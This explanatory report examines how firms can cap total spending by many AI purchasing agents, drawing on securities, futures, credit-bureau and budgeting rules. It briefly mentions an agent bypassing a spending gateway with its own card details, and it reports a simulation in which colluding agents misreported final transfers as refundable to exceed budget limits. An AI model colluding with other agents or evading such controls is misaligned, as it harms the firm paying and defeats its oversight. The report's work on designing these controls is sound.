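| Strategy | Wants to buy | Allowed with fixed sub-limits | Allowed by a central gateway |
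|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| B | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| C | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $2.2 million | $2.8 million |

The sub-limits block $600,000 of A's orders even though the firm has $800,000 of unused capacity. The SEC accepts this kind of waste. In its example, a broker divides a customer's $1 million credit limit into $200,000 at each of five trading venues. Even if the customer spends less than $200,000 at one venue, the broker can't raise the limit at another, because it has to set each venue's limit as if the customer had reached the limit at all the others.

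Sub-limits are faster than a gateway because each strategy can check its own total on its own machine, while a gateway has to receive every order and handle them one at a time. If each check takes 50 microseconds and all three strategies send an order at once, the last order waits 100 microseconds before its check begins. Messages between cities can add several milliseconds. Some trading strategies would lose money from such a delay, but an order for toner can wait a second.

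Sub-limits also reduce the damage from a malfunction. If strategy A malfunctions, a sub-limit stops it at $1 million, but a gateway that checks only the total could let it use the whole $3 million and leave nothing for B and C. If the gateway failed, all three strategies would stop. The firm could combine the two methods by capping each strategy at $2 million and having the gateway enforce the $3 million total. Strategy A could then make its $1.6 million of purchases, and a single malfunctioning strategy could use at most two-thirds of the total limit.

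The combined approach seems best for a purchasing firm, which can keep the $1,000 cap on each instance to contain mistakes and add a gateway that enforces the $3,000 ceiling. Fixed shares of the ceiling are more useful if some agents can't reach the gateway.

### Positions in several accounts

A broker's check covers only the orders that go through that broker. A fund that trades through five brokers has five credit thresholds, and no broker necessarily knows about the other four.

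The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) deals with a similar problem in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. To prevent harm from excessive speculation, it limits the size of the speculative position a trader can hold in certain contracts, such as those for grain. A trader could get around these limits by spreading a large position across many accounts.

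The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) requires a trader to add up the positions in every account whose trading it controls or in which it owns at least 10%. The trader must also include the positions of anyone it has agreed to act with, even if the agreement is only implied. Some companies objected that an owner may have no say in how a subsidiary trades. The CFTC kept the ownership test because ownership is usually easy to establish, while regulators would have to investigate control case by case.

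The futures rule requires the owner to show independence, unlike the bank rule on businesses with a common owner. That is a better default for AI agents because a firm can easily start new ones.

An owner can get an exemption if it and the company it partly owns meet five conditions. They must:

- not know about each other's trading decisions;
- use trading systems that are separately developed and independent;
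- have written procedures, including separate physical locations, that keep each from learning about the other's trades;
- not share employees who control trading decisions; and
- not have risk management systems that reveal trades or strategies to the employees who control the other's trading.

A corporate group can also avoid needing the exemption by dividing the limit among its subsidiaries. The CFTC suggests that a parent could give each of three subsidiaries 30% of the limit and keep the other 10% in reserve, in case they all slightly exceed their shares.

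### Whether copies of one model are independent

The exemption doesn't help a firm that runs five instances in its own accounts, because it owns and controls them all. But suppose a company owns 30% of another, and each uses its own copy of the same AI agent to trade wheat futures. The copies run on separate servers and never communicate. The companies can easily meet the condition that neither knows the other's trading decisions, but it is much less clear that their trading systems are independent.

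The CFTC defines a trading system as a process or method for deciding the timing and direction of trades. It distinguishes this from an execution platform, which only places trades that someone has already decided to make. Two companies may share an execution platform if neither can see the other's trades. So if human traders decide what to buy and the agents only place the orders, the companies can probably keep their exemption even though the agents are copies.

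If agents decide what to buy, whether two companies' trading systems count as independent depends partly on who configured the agents. The rule allows both companies to use the same off-the-shelf software, or even customised software, as long as they couldn't use it to coordinate indirectly. The CFTC was particularly concerned about companies that use the same system and know each other's settings. The systems weren't separately developed if one company wrote the agent's instructions and gave them to the other. But the companies can reasonably argue that their systems are independent if each wrote its own instructions for a model that anyone can buy.

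The argument against them is that copies can act alike without any contact. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a research and advocacy group, told the CFTC that off-the-shelf algorithms could produce unintended coordination. The CFTC itself warned that trading systems that were not developed separately could apply similar strategies even if the companies shared no information about their trades. An AI model bought from a vendor may determine more of a decision than ordinary trading software does, so two copies may still behave similarly when given separate instructions.

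A regulator could test whether two copies of a model act independently by giving them the same market data and measuring how often they make the same trade. It could then run the same test on agents built on different models. If the copies agree much more often, separate servers and locked doors are weak evidence of independence.

Another part of the futures rule seems to fit identical copies even better. A trader that holds or controls positions in more than one account with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add those positions together, whatever share of each account it owns, and none of the exemptions applies. But the rule doesn't define the phrase, and industry groups complained that they couldn't tell when two strategies were similar enough. In the CFTC's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017), the agency's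 staff agreed to limit enforcement of the requirement. According to the National Law Review (2019), the requirement now applies only when a trader deliberately uses such accounts to get around the position limits.

That relief was temporary, but the staff kept extending it. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025) reports that the latest extension has no fixed end date and will last until a future rule on the subject takes effect. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders still weren't filing the reports in the 2016 rule as of April 2026. The rule originally looked at whether strategies were alike, but in practice it now depends on intent, so it would miss copies that build up a large position by accident.

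A firm's spending ceiling doesn't need an exemption for agents that decide independently. Such an exemption makes sense for position limits because they exist to prevent harm to the market, and traders who really do decide separately are less likely to push prices in one direction. The spending ceiling protects the firm's own money, so only the agents' total spending matters.

### A gateway for purchasing agents

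The market access rule works largely because investors can't reach an exchange without a broker. Purchasing agents can reach sellers in many more ways. One instance might pay by card, another from a cryptocurrency wallet, and a third through a supplier account billed at the end of the month.

A firm can build its own gateway by keeping all the card numbers, wallet keys and supplier logins in one system. The instances would send purchase requests to that system, which would place each order only if the total stayed under $3,000. An instance that has its own copy of the company card number can bypass the gateway, like a trader with naked access.

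Even this would not catch every commitment. An instance with an email account can agree to buy $900 of toner on 30 days' credit without using a card or a login, and the seller may be able to hold the firm to the deal. The firm would need to stop its instances from sending such emails or tell its suppliers that it will honor only orders placed through the gateway.

Trading firms haven't solved the problem of coverage either. Under the SEC staff's answers, a broker has to count only securities orders that go to exchanges and similar trading systems. It doesn't have to deduct a customer's futures trades from the threshold, although it should consider the customer's activity in all markets when it sets the threshold. Similarly, if a purchasing firm's instances can spend up to $500 a day through a supplier account that the gateway doesn't track, the firm could set the gateway's limit at $2,500.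 This works only if the supplier enforces the $500 limit.

The staff also say that a broker with separate control systems must coordinate them. If a firm sets a $3,000 limit with its card provider and another $3,000 limit on its wallet, its agents can spend $6,000 in total.

The rule also bars a broker from handing control of its credit thresholds to a customer, because the customer would then be policing itself. For the same reason, an orchestrator shouldn't be able to raise the ceiling on its own sub-agents. A manager could raise it on a busy day and record why, as brokers do.

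A broker has a strong reason to enforce its limits because its own money is at risk if a customer can't pay. Sellers and card issuers have less reason to enforce the firm's ceiling. A seller earns more with each extra order, and a card issuer will usually get its money as long as the firm is solvent. The firm therefore has to enforce the ceiling itself or pay someone to do it.

Purchases are also harder to value and reverse than trades. A broker can use market prices to calculate a customer's exposure at any moment, and a trading firm can usually sell shares it didn't mean to buy. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A purchasing firm that accidentally signs five annual software contracts may have to pay for all of them in full and may be unable to resell them.

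## Loan stacking and credit bureaus

A purchasing firm can't count orders that bypass its gateway, and a seller on one platform can't see what the firm's agents have promised on another. Lenders have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In loan stacking, a borrower takes loans from several lenders before any of them sees the other loans. Lenders learn about each other's loans mainly through credit bureaus, which collect their records and send them a report on each borrower.

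Definitions of loan stacking differ on whether the borrower must have bad intent. *How Loan Stacking Can Impact Lenders and Consumers* (2026), by Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, limits the term to people who don't intend to repay. Its example is someone who opens three credit cards in one day, before the first appears on their credit report. *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (2025), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, applies the term to any borrower who owes money to two or more buy now, pay later lenders at once. This broader definition suits AI agents better, because five instances can run up debts with five sellers without any bad intent.

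### How late reports let debts build up

Suppose a café owner has no debts, can afford to repay about $20,000, and asks three online lenders for $15,000 each. Lenders A and B send their records to the bureau at the end of each month. Lender C doesn't report at all.

| Date | What happens | Debt on the bureau's file | Actual debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Lender A pays out $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
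| 3 March | Lender B pays out $15,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 4 March | Lender C pays out $15,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| 3 April | The bureau adds the records from A and B | $30,000 | $45,000 |

All three lenders check the file before they pay, and all three see a borrower with no debts. Each loan would have been sensible on its own. This is the same race condition that lets two agents spend the same balance, except that the gap between checking and recording lasts a month. In April, the file still understates the borrower's debt by $15,000 because lender C's loan never appears in it.

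Both causes were common when online lending took off. Experian's *Stacking, the Invisible Threat in Online Lending* (2016) explains that online lenders could approve and fund a small business loan much faster than they could report it, and that some never reported it. A lender's request for a credit report can also warn other lenders, but Fortune (2016) found that even a formal "hard" check could take about 30 days to appear. Many lenders began with "soft" checks, which other lenders usually can't see. According to the loan marketplace Lendio, a 2015 study by the credit bureau TransUnion attributed $39 million of lenders' written-off debt, or 7.8% of the total, to stacking.

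### Why a new loan hurts earlier lenders

Suppose lender A lends $10,000 to someone with a 5% chance of default, and would recover nothing after a default. Its expected loss is $500. Lender B then lends the same person another $10,000, and the added debt raises the chance of default to 15%. Lender A's expected loss rises to $1,500. Lender B can charge a rate that reflects the higher risk, but lender A has already set its rate and receives nothing for the extra $1,000 of expected loss.

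Bizer and DeMarzo (1992) showed in *Sequential Banking* that giving lender A the first claim on the borrower's assets doesn't fully solve this. In their model, people with more debt make less effort to repay, so a later loan makes an earlier one riskier even if the earlier lender is first in line. Lenders expect this and charge more from the start. Borrowers can't make a believable promise to stop at one loan, even if they want to, so they end up with higher interest rates, more debt and more defaults than if they could commit to a single bank.

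The result assumes that repayment depends on the borrower's effort, that lenders can't directly control that effort, and that nothing stops the borrower from going to another lender. It wouldn't apply to an agent that pays from money its principal has already set aside for that purchase.

If lenders tell each other how much each customer owes, they can refuse to add to a debt that is already too large. Jappelli and Pagano (2005), in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*, argue that this removes the incentive to over-borrow, and that lenders who can't see the total will ration credit, charge more or demand collateral. But Bennardo, Pagano and Piccolo (2008), in *Multiple-Bank Lending, Creditor Rights and Information Sharing*, found that when the value of borrowers' collateral is very volatile, a lender can use the shared records to find rivals' customers who have little debt, and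 lend them more at the rivals' expense. This problem disappears in their model if the first lender can also monitor what its customer borrows later.

Lenders also have to want to share their records. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models banks that know their local applicants well but know nothing about people who arrive from elsewhere. Banks gain from exchanging records if customers move often and differ widely in reliability, if the market is large, and if information technology is good. They gain less if new competitors could use the records to win customers. The model assumes that each customer borrows from one bank at a time, so it helps explain why bureaus exist but doesn't show that they prevent stacking.

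### What bureaus have changed

The best evidence on introducing a credit bureau comes from Guatemala, where the microfinance lender Genesis connected its 39 branches to a new bureau, Crediref, between August 2001 and January 2003. *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2009) compared branches that had joined with those that had not. Genesis didn't choose the order at random, but the researchers found no sign that the order depended on how well branches' loans were performing. Borrowers didn't know about the bureau, so any early effect came from the lender's decisions.

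Genesis replaced many of its customers. The share of individual borrowers who left after a loan rose by about 14 percentage points from 51%, and the share of loans that went to new customers rose by a similar amount from 42%. The share of new individual customers who paid substantial late fees on their first loan fell by 24%, but serious delinquency didn't change. In a related study of the same bureau, Luoto and McIntosh (2005) found that arrears fell by 2 to 3.5 percentage points within six months.

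In 2004, the researchers told 5,000 randomly chosen members of borrowing groups how the bureau worked. Repayment improved modestly and temporarily. But these borrowers also became about 10% more likely to take a loan from another lender, since they now knew that a good record with Genesis would help them elsewhere. Some coped with the extra debt much better than others. A bureau informs lenders but doesn't cap borrowing, and it makes a second loan easier for some people to get.

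A study in Mexico suggests that lenders may add to a customer's debts even when they can see those debts. *The Extension of Credit with Nonexclusive Contracts and Sequential Banking Externalities* (De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira, 2023) uses credit card applications to a large bank. An earlier version, *Sequential Banking* (2017), reports that the bank approved far more applicants just above a credit score cutoff than just below it. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a difference in later defaults was probably due to the card.

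A new credit line raised default on earlier loans by 19 percentage points for applicants with low scores, but lowered it by 5.9 points for those with high scores, because they used the new credit to smooth their payments. The bank had data from Mexico's credit bureau when it made its decisions. Mexican law forbids a bank to change a loan's terms because of how the customer treats other lenders, so earlier lenders couldn't respond by raising their rates. A registry of agents' commitments would have the same weakness if it showed sellers the total but left each of them free to accept another order.

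### Buy now, pay later

Among large consumer markets, buy now, pay later lending comes closest to a system of small, fast commitments that nobody adds up. A shopper typically pays a quarter of the price at checkout and the rest in three interest-free instalments over six weeks. The average purchase in 2022 was $142. For years, lenders generally didn't report these loans to the main credit bureaus. According to Fortune (2025), the bureaus had no standard way to record the loans because they didn't fit existing models of lending.

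The CFPB got around this by ordering six large lenders to hand over a sample of their loans from 2017 to 2022 and matching these with credit records. At some point in 2022, about 63% of borrowers had two or more such loans at once, and 33% had them with different lenders. The CFPB counted two loans as simultaneous if the borrower took out the second within 42 days of the first, which is the usual length of a loan. The 33% figure is probably too low, because one company with about 19% of transactions didn't supply enough detail for matching.

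Stacking didn't usually end in default. Borrowers defaulted on about 2% of these loans between 2019 and 2022, compared with 10% of their credit cards. The CFPB attributes the gap partly to automatic repayments, which most of the lenders require. But the low default rate doesn't show that borrowers could afford the loans, since an automatic payment can leave someone short for another bill. Taburet (2025) found that Brazilian borrowers in difficulty often keep paying one credit card and default on others.

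Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. In April 2025, the lender Affirm extended its reporting to cover all its buy now, pay later loans, which it now reports to Experian and TransUnion. In June, FICO, which produces the most widely used US credit scores, announced new scores that include such loans. Axios' *FICO to incorporate buy-now-pay-later loans into credit scores* (2025) describes a simulation by FICO and Affirm in which scores rose or stayed the same for most people with five or more Affirm loans.

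That didn't persuade Affirm's rivals Klarna and Afterpay to follow, Grant (2025) reported that August in *Klarna and Afterpay Opt Not to Send BNPL Data to Credit Bureaus*. Afterpay said it would wait for concrete evidence that reporting would help its customers' scores, according to Axios' *Buy-now-pay-later companies get cold feet about handing data to credit bureaus* (2025). In June 2026, the consumer guide Credit Plainly's *Buy Now, Pay Later Credit Reporting* still warned that whether a loan appears depends on the lender, the product and sometimes the bureau. Americans spent more than $160 billion through these plans in 2025, according to research by Federal Reserve economists reported in Broderick's *Americans spent more than $160 billion last year* (2026).

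### One principal on several platforms

Suppose each of the firm's five instances orders $900 of goods on a different platform, and every platform gives the firm 30 days to pay. No platform can see that the firm owes $4,500 in total.

If the firm has enough money to pay all five sellers, only the firm has a problem. But if it has just $3,000, the sellers lose money too. Three sellers would each have received their full $900, whereas five sharing the money equally get $600 each, so the last two orders cost each of the first three sellers $300. Loan stacking harms earlier lenders in the same way.

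Unlike most people who stack loans, the firm wants others to count its commitments. It is like a borrower who would gladly promise to stop at one loan. The firm's promise to stay within its $3,000 ceiling would become believable if it gave that ceiling to an independent registry and sellers accepted only orders the registry had approved.

A firm that sends every order through its own gateway doesn't need a registry to protect itself. A registry is more useful for commitments the gateway can't catch, such as an order an agent places by email. Sellers may also trust a registry more than the firm's own figures, since a firm in financial trouble has a reason to understate what it owes. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, has proposed a shared record for agent payments.

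### What a registry of commitments would need

The registry would have to attach every commitment to the right principal, so it would need an identifier that belongs to the principal and stays the same across instances, sessions and wallets. Deciding which related companies count as one principal is a separate and hard problem. Jappelli and Pagano describe the Italian industrial group Ferruzzi, which borrowed through many of its nearly 300 companies. Lenders didn't know the full extent of its debts, which had reached almost $20 billion when it got into difficulty in 1993.

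Platforms would need to record each commitment before accepting it, not at the end of the month, and include the firm's full exposure, such as later payments on a subscription. They would also need to report cancellations and refunds just as quickly, or the registry would block purchases that are still within the firm's cap.

A registry that covers only some platforms has the same gap as the café owner's file. Private credit bureaus encourage lenders to report by letting only contributors see the data, and they can fine or expel those that send late or inaccurate records. Many countries also have public credit registers, usually run by central banks, and lenders must report every loan above a set size to them. Bennardo and colleagues found that lenders don't always share information voluntarily even when sharing would benefit the market, which can justify a legal duty to report. A size threshold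 would be a mistake for agents' purchases, because an agent could make thousands of payments below it.

Finally, the registry needs rules about who may see a record and how to correct it. When Jappelli and Pagano compared national rules in 2005, anyone in Argentina could look up a debtor, US law required an acceptable purpose such as granting credit, and several European countries also required the borrower's consent. Consent fits this case best because a principal could sign each request when its agent places an order. The principal should also be able to see its own entries, dispute them and get a quick answer.

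### Objections

A full record of a firm's purchases would be valuable to competitors, who could guess from orders for packaging, advertising and warehouse space that the firm was about to launch a product. But the registry needs to record only the principal, amount, time and order number of each purchase, not what the agent bought. It also doesn't need to reveal much to sellers. Public credit registers typically show a borrower's total debt without listing individual loans, and Crediref hides which lender made each loan. A commitments registry could reveal even less by showing only whether an order fits under the ceiling.

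Even yes-or-no answers leak information if a seller can ask as many questions as it likes. A seller could work out how much of a $3,000 ceiling was left, to the nearest dollar, in twelve questions by halving the range of possible amounts each time. Requiring the principal's signature on every request would prevent this. The registry's operator would still see every amount, which is a serious drawback if the principals include private individuals. They should be free to stay out of the registry, though a legal duty to report every commitment would make that difficult.

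Mistakes are harder to rule out. If a platform loses a confirmation and records one $900 order twice, the firm appears to have $1,200 left instead of $2,100, and its agents can place one more $900 order instead of two. A unique number for each order would let the registry catch most duplicates. An error would also do less harm than one on a credit report, where US law lets most bad entries stay on file for seven years, because the registry's daily total resets each morning. The harm could be greater if lenders or sellers began using the registry to judge whether a customer is reliable, since an agent that often hit its ceiling could make its principal look like a poor risk. The rules should therefore forbid this use and require old entries to be deleted.

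Credit bureaus are far too slow for software that places five orders in a second, mainly because lenders send their records in batches. Equifax already sells a faster service to Canadian car dealers. According to its sales page, *Why Choose Loan Stacking Intercept?*, the service flags people who apply for several loans at once, before any of the loans reaches their credit file. The page gives no results, but it shows that a bureau can track applications as well as completed loans. Stockbrokers' systems also check an order against a customer's total before sending it.

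Cost is a bigger obstacle than speed for very small payments. Crediref charged between $0.67 and $1.60 per check, and Genesis rarely checked its smallest borrowers, partly because of the price. Even $0.67 is about twice the average x402 payment of $0.32. A registry would have to be much cheaper, or let a platform get approval for $20 at a time and use it for many small payments.

The platforms may be the hardest to persuade. A platform that reports its customers' orders shows rivals who its best customers are, and each order the registry refuses is a lost sale. Hiding the platforms' names, as Crediref does with lenders, partly addresses the first concern. Platforms that own a registry could also use it to shut out competitors. In Mexico, two attempts to start rival credit bureaus failed because the banks, which already had their own bureau, wouldn't supply data.

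A large firm could overcome some of this reluctance by buying only from platforms that report, but a small firm has less influence. Klarna and Afterpay show that companies can refuse for a long time if reporting offers them little. A registry would therefore probably start with platforms that sell on credit, because they lose money when a customer has promised too much elsewhere. Until others joined, a firm could rely on the registry's total only if its agents used no other platforms.

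## What a ceiling on the principal should count

Before a gateway or a registry can add up a firm's commitments, someone has to decide which agents belong to the firm and how much each commitment counts toward the ceiling. Both decisions depend on what the ceiling is meant to protect.

### The case for limiting the principal

The firm probably owes the full $4,500, so it needs to control the total. Capping each agent doesn't do that, because agents are easy to add and each new one raises their combined limit by $1,000. The limit therefore has to apply to the firm as a whole.

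Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company whose purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. A price alert sometimes made all the agents more likely to buy at once. Individual limits kept the losses from ten agents within the company's tolerance. With fifty agents, losses exceeded that tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the amount. With a thousand, they reached 48 times the amount. A shared budget kept losses to about half the company's tolerance, however many agents it had. Mohammadi chose the demand and prices, so these multiples aren't forecasts, but they show how quickly individual limits stop working as a company adds agents.

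Limits on payees or mandates can fail in the same way. Dakota, a payments platform, warns that a monthly limit of $10,000 per payee lets an agent pay three payees $30,000 in total. Adding a fourth payee raises that to $40,000 without anyone changing a limit. Replacing a mandate on Dakota resets the spending count, but amending it doesn't, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit has $11,000 left if someone raises the limit to $20,000.

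The argument fails if the firm can make sure it never runs more than three instances. It also fails if the agents can spend only from prepaid wallets that hold $3,000 in total and don't refill automatically, because the money in the wallets is already a ceiling.

### Limits in layers

The firm should keep the $1,000 cap on each instance as well as the $3,000 ceiling, because otherwise one faulty agent could spend the whole shared allowance. It could also split its five instances into two groups and limit each group to $1,800. Every purchase would then have to fit within all three limits, and a faulty group would leave at least $1,200 for the other.

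The two group limits add up to $3,600, which is deliberately more than the ceiling so that either group can use more than half of the money on a day when the other needs less. In Mohammadi's simulation, limiting a faulty group of agents to 60% of the total raised the share of work that a non-faulty group could complete from 48% to 89%.

Layered limits already exist for the fees agents incur when they use AI models. Lens' *Spending Controls* gives the example of $100 a month for an agent, $1,000 for its team and $5,000 for the whole organisation. An agent that reaches $100 stops while the rest of its team continues.

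The inner layers help less when many agents develop the same fault. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that when a vendor updates a model, every agent built on it may change at once, and recommends monitoring the total across all such agents. In the worst case, the firm's faulty instances would spend the whole $3,000 and leave nothing for useful work, but they couldn't spend more.

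Running out of money can also stop useful work even when nothing is faulty. If three instances buy $900 of toner each, the ceiling blocks a fourth from replacing a broken server. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert and 14% of the purchases the alert caused, but then blocked routine purchases until the next period. Doubling the budget left more room, but losses then exceeded the company's tolerance in up to a third of runs.

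A better solution is to let a manager approve exceptions. When Mohammadi added an approver who could allow up to 50 further transactions per period, 93% of the routine work after the alert went ahead, which added $75,000 of exposure. The system recorded this exposure separately instead of raising the ordinary budget, so the company could see how much extra risk someone had chosen to take. The firm could also reserve $500 of its ceiling for urgent orders, so that toner orders can't use up the money for the server.

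The remaining objection is that everything depends on one system. On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services failed because of an error in the software that checks customers' quotas. Google reported that a policy update contained blank fields by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its systems copied the update around the world within seconds, and the quota software crashed in every region. According to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), that software also authorises every request from customers' programs, so the fault stopped valid requests.

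A firm has to choose in advance what its agents do when the ledger is down. Lens lets requests through if its budget service is unavailable. That is reasonable for small model fees, but for purchases it would remove the firm's ceiling while nobody could see the total. Stopping every purchase is safer but could delay urgent orders. As a compromise, each of the five instances could have $100 to spend during an outage, with $500 of the ceiling reserved to cover it. The ceiling would still hold if, until the ledger recovered, no new instance could start and no instance could get a second $100.

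### Who counts as one principal

There are three common ways to decide whether agents should share a ceiling. A test of common ownership combines agents that spend the same owner's money. A test of common control combines agents that the same person or organisation directs, and a test of common purpose combines agents that are working towards the same goal. They often disagree:

| Agents | Common ownership | Common control | Common purpose | Sensible ceiling |
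|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's two agents, spending from a joint account | Combine | Separate | Depends on the purchase | One for the account |
| Agents of a parent company and its subsidiary | Combine | Usually combine | Depends on the purchase | One each, plus one for the group |
| An employee's personal agent and company agent | Separate | Combine | Usually separate | One each |
| A travel platform's agents, booking for thousands of customers | Separate | Combine | Separate | One per customer, plus one for the platform's own money |

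What matters for a spending ceiling is who would have to pay, and tests of ownership, control and purpose can each get this wrong. Ownership is the easiest to check, but it can include money that a parent company would never have to pay. Control identifies who can stop the agents, which isn't always who pays for them. Purpose helps catch someone who splits one order among several companies, but it would miss five unrelated purchases from the same account.

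Bank regulators face a similar problem when they limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lending Limits* combines loans to separate borrowers if they would repay from the same source and neither has enough other income. It also combines them if the borrowers are under common control and at least half of one's annual income comes from the other, or at least half of its spending goes to the other. Common control alone isn't enough. These tests still leave room for dispute. OCC's *Appeal of Potential Violation of the Legal Lending Limit* (1999) describes a case in which examiners combined a bank's loans to six individuals. The regulator's lawyers agreed, and the bank appealed again.

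The lending rules for partnerships could be a model for joint accounts. A loan to a partnership counts against every partner who is liable for its debts, but a loan to one partner doesn't normally count against the partnership. A purchase from the joint account could likewise count towards any ceiling that either member of the couple has set for themselves, while a purchase from one member's own money would count only towards that member's ceiling.

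The regulations don't combine loans to a parent and its subsidiary unless the borrowers meet one of the tests, but they separately cap a bank's total lending to a corporate group at 50% of the bank's capital. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures*, an international standard, banks also consider whether one company has guaranteed another's debts. A firm should consider this too. If it has promised to pay its subsidiary's suppliers, the subsidiary's purchases should count toward the firm's ceiling even if the two companies have nothing else in common.

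Checking every pair of customers for connections would be a lot of work for a registry or a platform. The Basel standard requires a bank to look for economic ties only when its total exposure to one customer exceeds 5% of its core capital. Because the threshold applies to the total, a customer can't avoid it by splitting a large amount into small payments.

What a limit should count depends on its purpose, as the case of the employee with two agents shows. In an example from FinCEN, someone deposits $5,000 in cash in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account on the same day. A bank that knows this must report $11,000, because one person made both deposits and the report exists to help trace people. A spending ceiling exists to protect whoever pays. If the employee's personal agent buys a $600 phone and the company's agent buys $900 of toner, each purchase counts only towards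 its own payer's ceiling. But if the personal agent buys the toner and the employee claims the cost back, the company pays, so the purchase should count towards the company's ceiling.

The travel platform isn't the principal for its customers' bookings if the customers pay for them. But if it pays hotels first and collects from customers later, it bears the loss when they don't pay. It then needs its own ceiling on the total it has advanced across all customers.

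### Paid, promised and cancellable

Public bodies have long used encumbrance accounting, which sets money aside when an official places an order, not when the bill arrives. An encumbrance is money committed but not yet spent. California Department of General Services' *Encumbrances* (2020) explains that encumbrance accounting is meant to prevent overspending. The available balance is the budget minus spending and encumbrances.

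If an office with $3,000 orders $900 of paper, its available balance falls to $2,100 that day, although no money has left its account. If the bill comes to $850, the office replaces the $900 encumbrance with $850 of spending, and the balance rises to $2,150. If the supplier cancels, the whole $900 becomes available again. California tells agencies to release such money promptly, because forgotten commitments make a budget look smaller than it is.

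Some systems reserve money even earlier. Microsoft's *About purchase order encumbrances* describes a pre-encumbrance, which sets funds aside when someone requests a purchase, before any order exists. The University of Oregon also sets money aside for expected pay and for utility bills without a purchase order. California lets agencies estimate the total of their small purchases because recording each one takes too long. Software can record each purchase, so a firm with AI agents has less reason to accept the error in an estimate.

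The same method would give the firm this record partway through a day:

| Commitment | Status | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, delivered and paid for | Paid | $900 |
| Office chair that an instance is about to buy | Reserved | $400 |
| Printing, with payment due in 30 days | Promised | $300 |
| Software at $75 a month for at least twelve months | Recurring | $900 |
| Hotel room, free to cancel until 6 p.m. | Cancellable | $400 |
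| **Total** | | **$2,900** |

An instance is now about to offer $500 for a used printer. If the hotel room counts in full, the offer could bring the total to $3,400, so the ledger should reject it. If the room counts as nothing, the offer fits exactly, but the firm will be $400 over its ceiling if the seller accepts and nobody cancels the room by 6 p.m. The firm should count the room in full until the room is cancelled, unless its software will reliably cancel the room before the deadline when the money is needed.

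Mohammadi goes further and charges each transaction only for the loss likely to remain after refunds and other recovery, so a refundable order uses less of the budget than a final one. In the simulation, this let agents carry out 1.8 times as much business, by value, as they could under a ceiling that counted full prices. The method suits a firm that worries more about losses than about running out of cash, but it depends on accurate information. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the company's limit in 77% of runs. Even honest estimates can fail if many agents need refunds at once. When the alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

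Recurring payments need an end date. A ceiling could count a subscription with no minimum term as the payments due before the firm can first cancel, and count each renewal as a new commitment. Dakota lets a firm set the number of payments in a series, after which the account stops paying, so the total of an otherwise open-ended commitment is known.

A daily ceiling also resets at midnight, but the commitments made that day remain. If the firm's instances sign $3,000 of new contracts on each of 20 working days and pay nothing yet, the firm owes $60,000. It therefore needs a second ceiling on its total outstanding commitments.

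Agents can commit a principal to sell goods or services as well as to buy them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a limit on the total penalties that an agent could owe under its open contracts. Such a limit would matter if the firm's agents also sold services, because a contract that brings in $200 might carry a $2,000 penalty for late delivery.

Insurers have to control commitments of this kind when they let another company sell policies for them. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Binding Authority Agreement* (2015), a model contract for the Lloyd's of London insurance market, calls that company a coverholder. The agreement limits the size of each policy, the total premiums the coverholder may take on in twelve months, and the total exposure under all the policies. The coverholder also has to warn the insurers when premiums are likely to pass a chosen percentage of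 the premium limit, and it may not delegate its authority to issue policies.

Premiums roughly follow the claims that insurers expect, while exposure measures how much they might have to pay if many claims arrive together. A coverholder could insure a hundred houses beside the same river and stay well within its premium limit, even though one flood could ruin the insurers.

The Lloyd's contract also deals with some offers that customers haven't accepted. If policies can renew automatically, a coverholder whose authority ends must report any terms it has offered that customers can still accept. Such an offer hasn't cost the insurers anything yet, but they can no longer control whether it will cost them something later.

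### Twenty open offers

Suppose the firm's instances have sent 20 offers to buy used equipment for $500 each, and each offer has a 10% chance of being accepted. On average, two sellers accept and the firm pays $1,000. If all 20 accept, it pays $10,000.

The total passes $3,000 if at least seven sellers accept. If they decide independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them accept is C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sellers from 20. That gives 0.197% for seven, 0.036% for eight and 0.006% for nine or more. The chance of passing the ceiling is therefore about 0.24%, or one day in 420 if the firm sends 20 such offers every day.

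But sellers often respond to the same conditions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for correlated errors among AI agents, which also works as a rough model of these sellers. A fraction ρ of the time, all of them make the same decision, and otherwise they decide independently. The chance of passing the ceiling is (1 − ρ) × 0.24% + ρ × 10%. A correlation of ρ = 0.1 raises it to about 1.2%, and it reaches 10% if the sellers always decide alike.

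That formula can understate the risk because seven sellers can accept even if others refuse. Suppose business is slow one day in ten, and on those days each seller has a 40% chance of accepting. On other days the chance is about 6.7%, so the average is still 10%. The correlation between any two sellers is only about 0.11, but the chance of passing $3,000 rises to 7.5%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the slow days, when there is a 75% chance that at least seven sellers accept.

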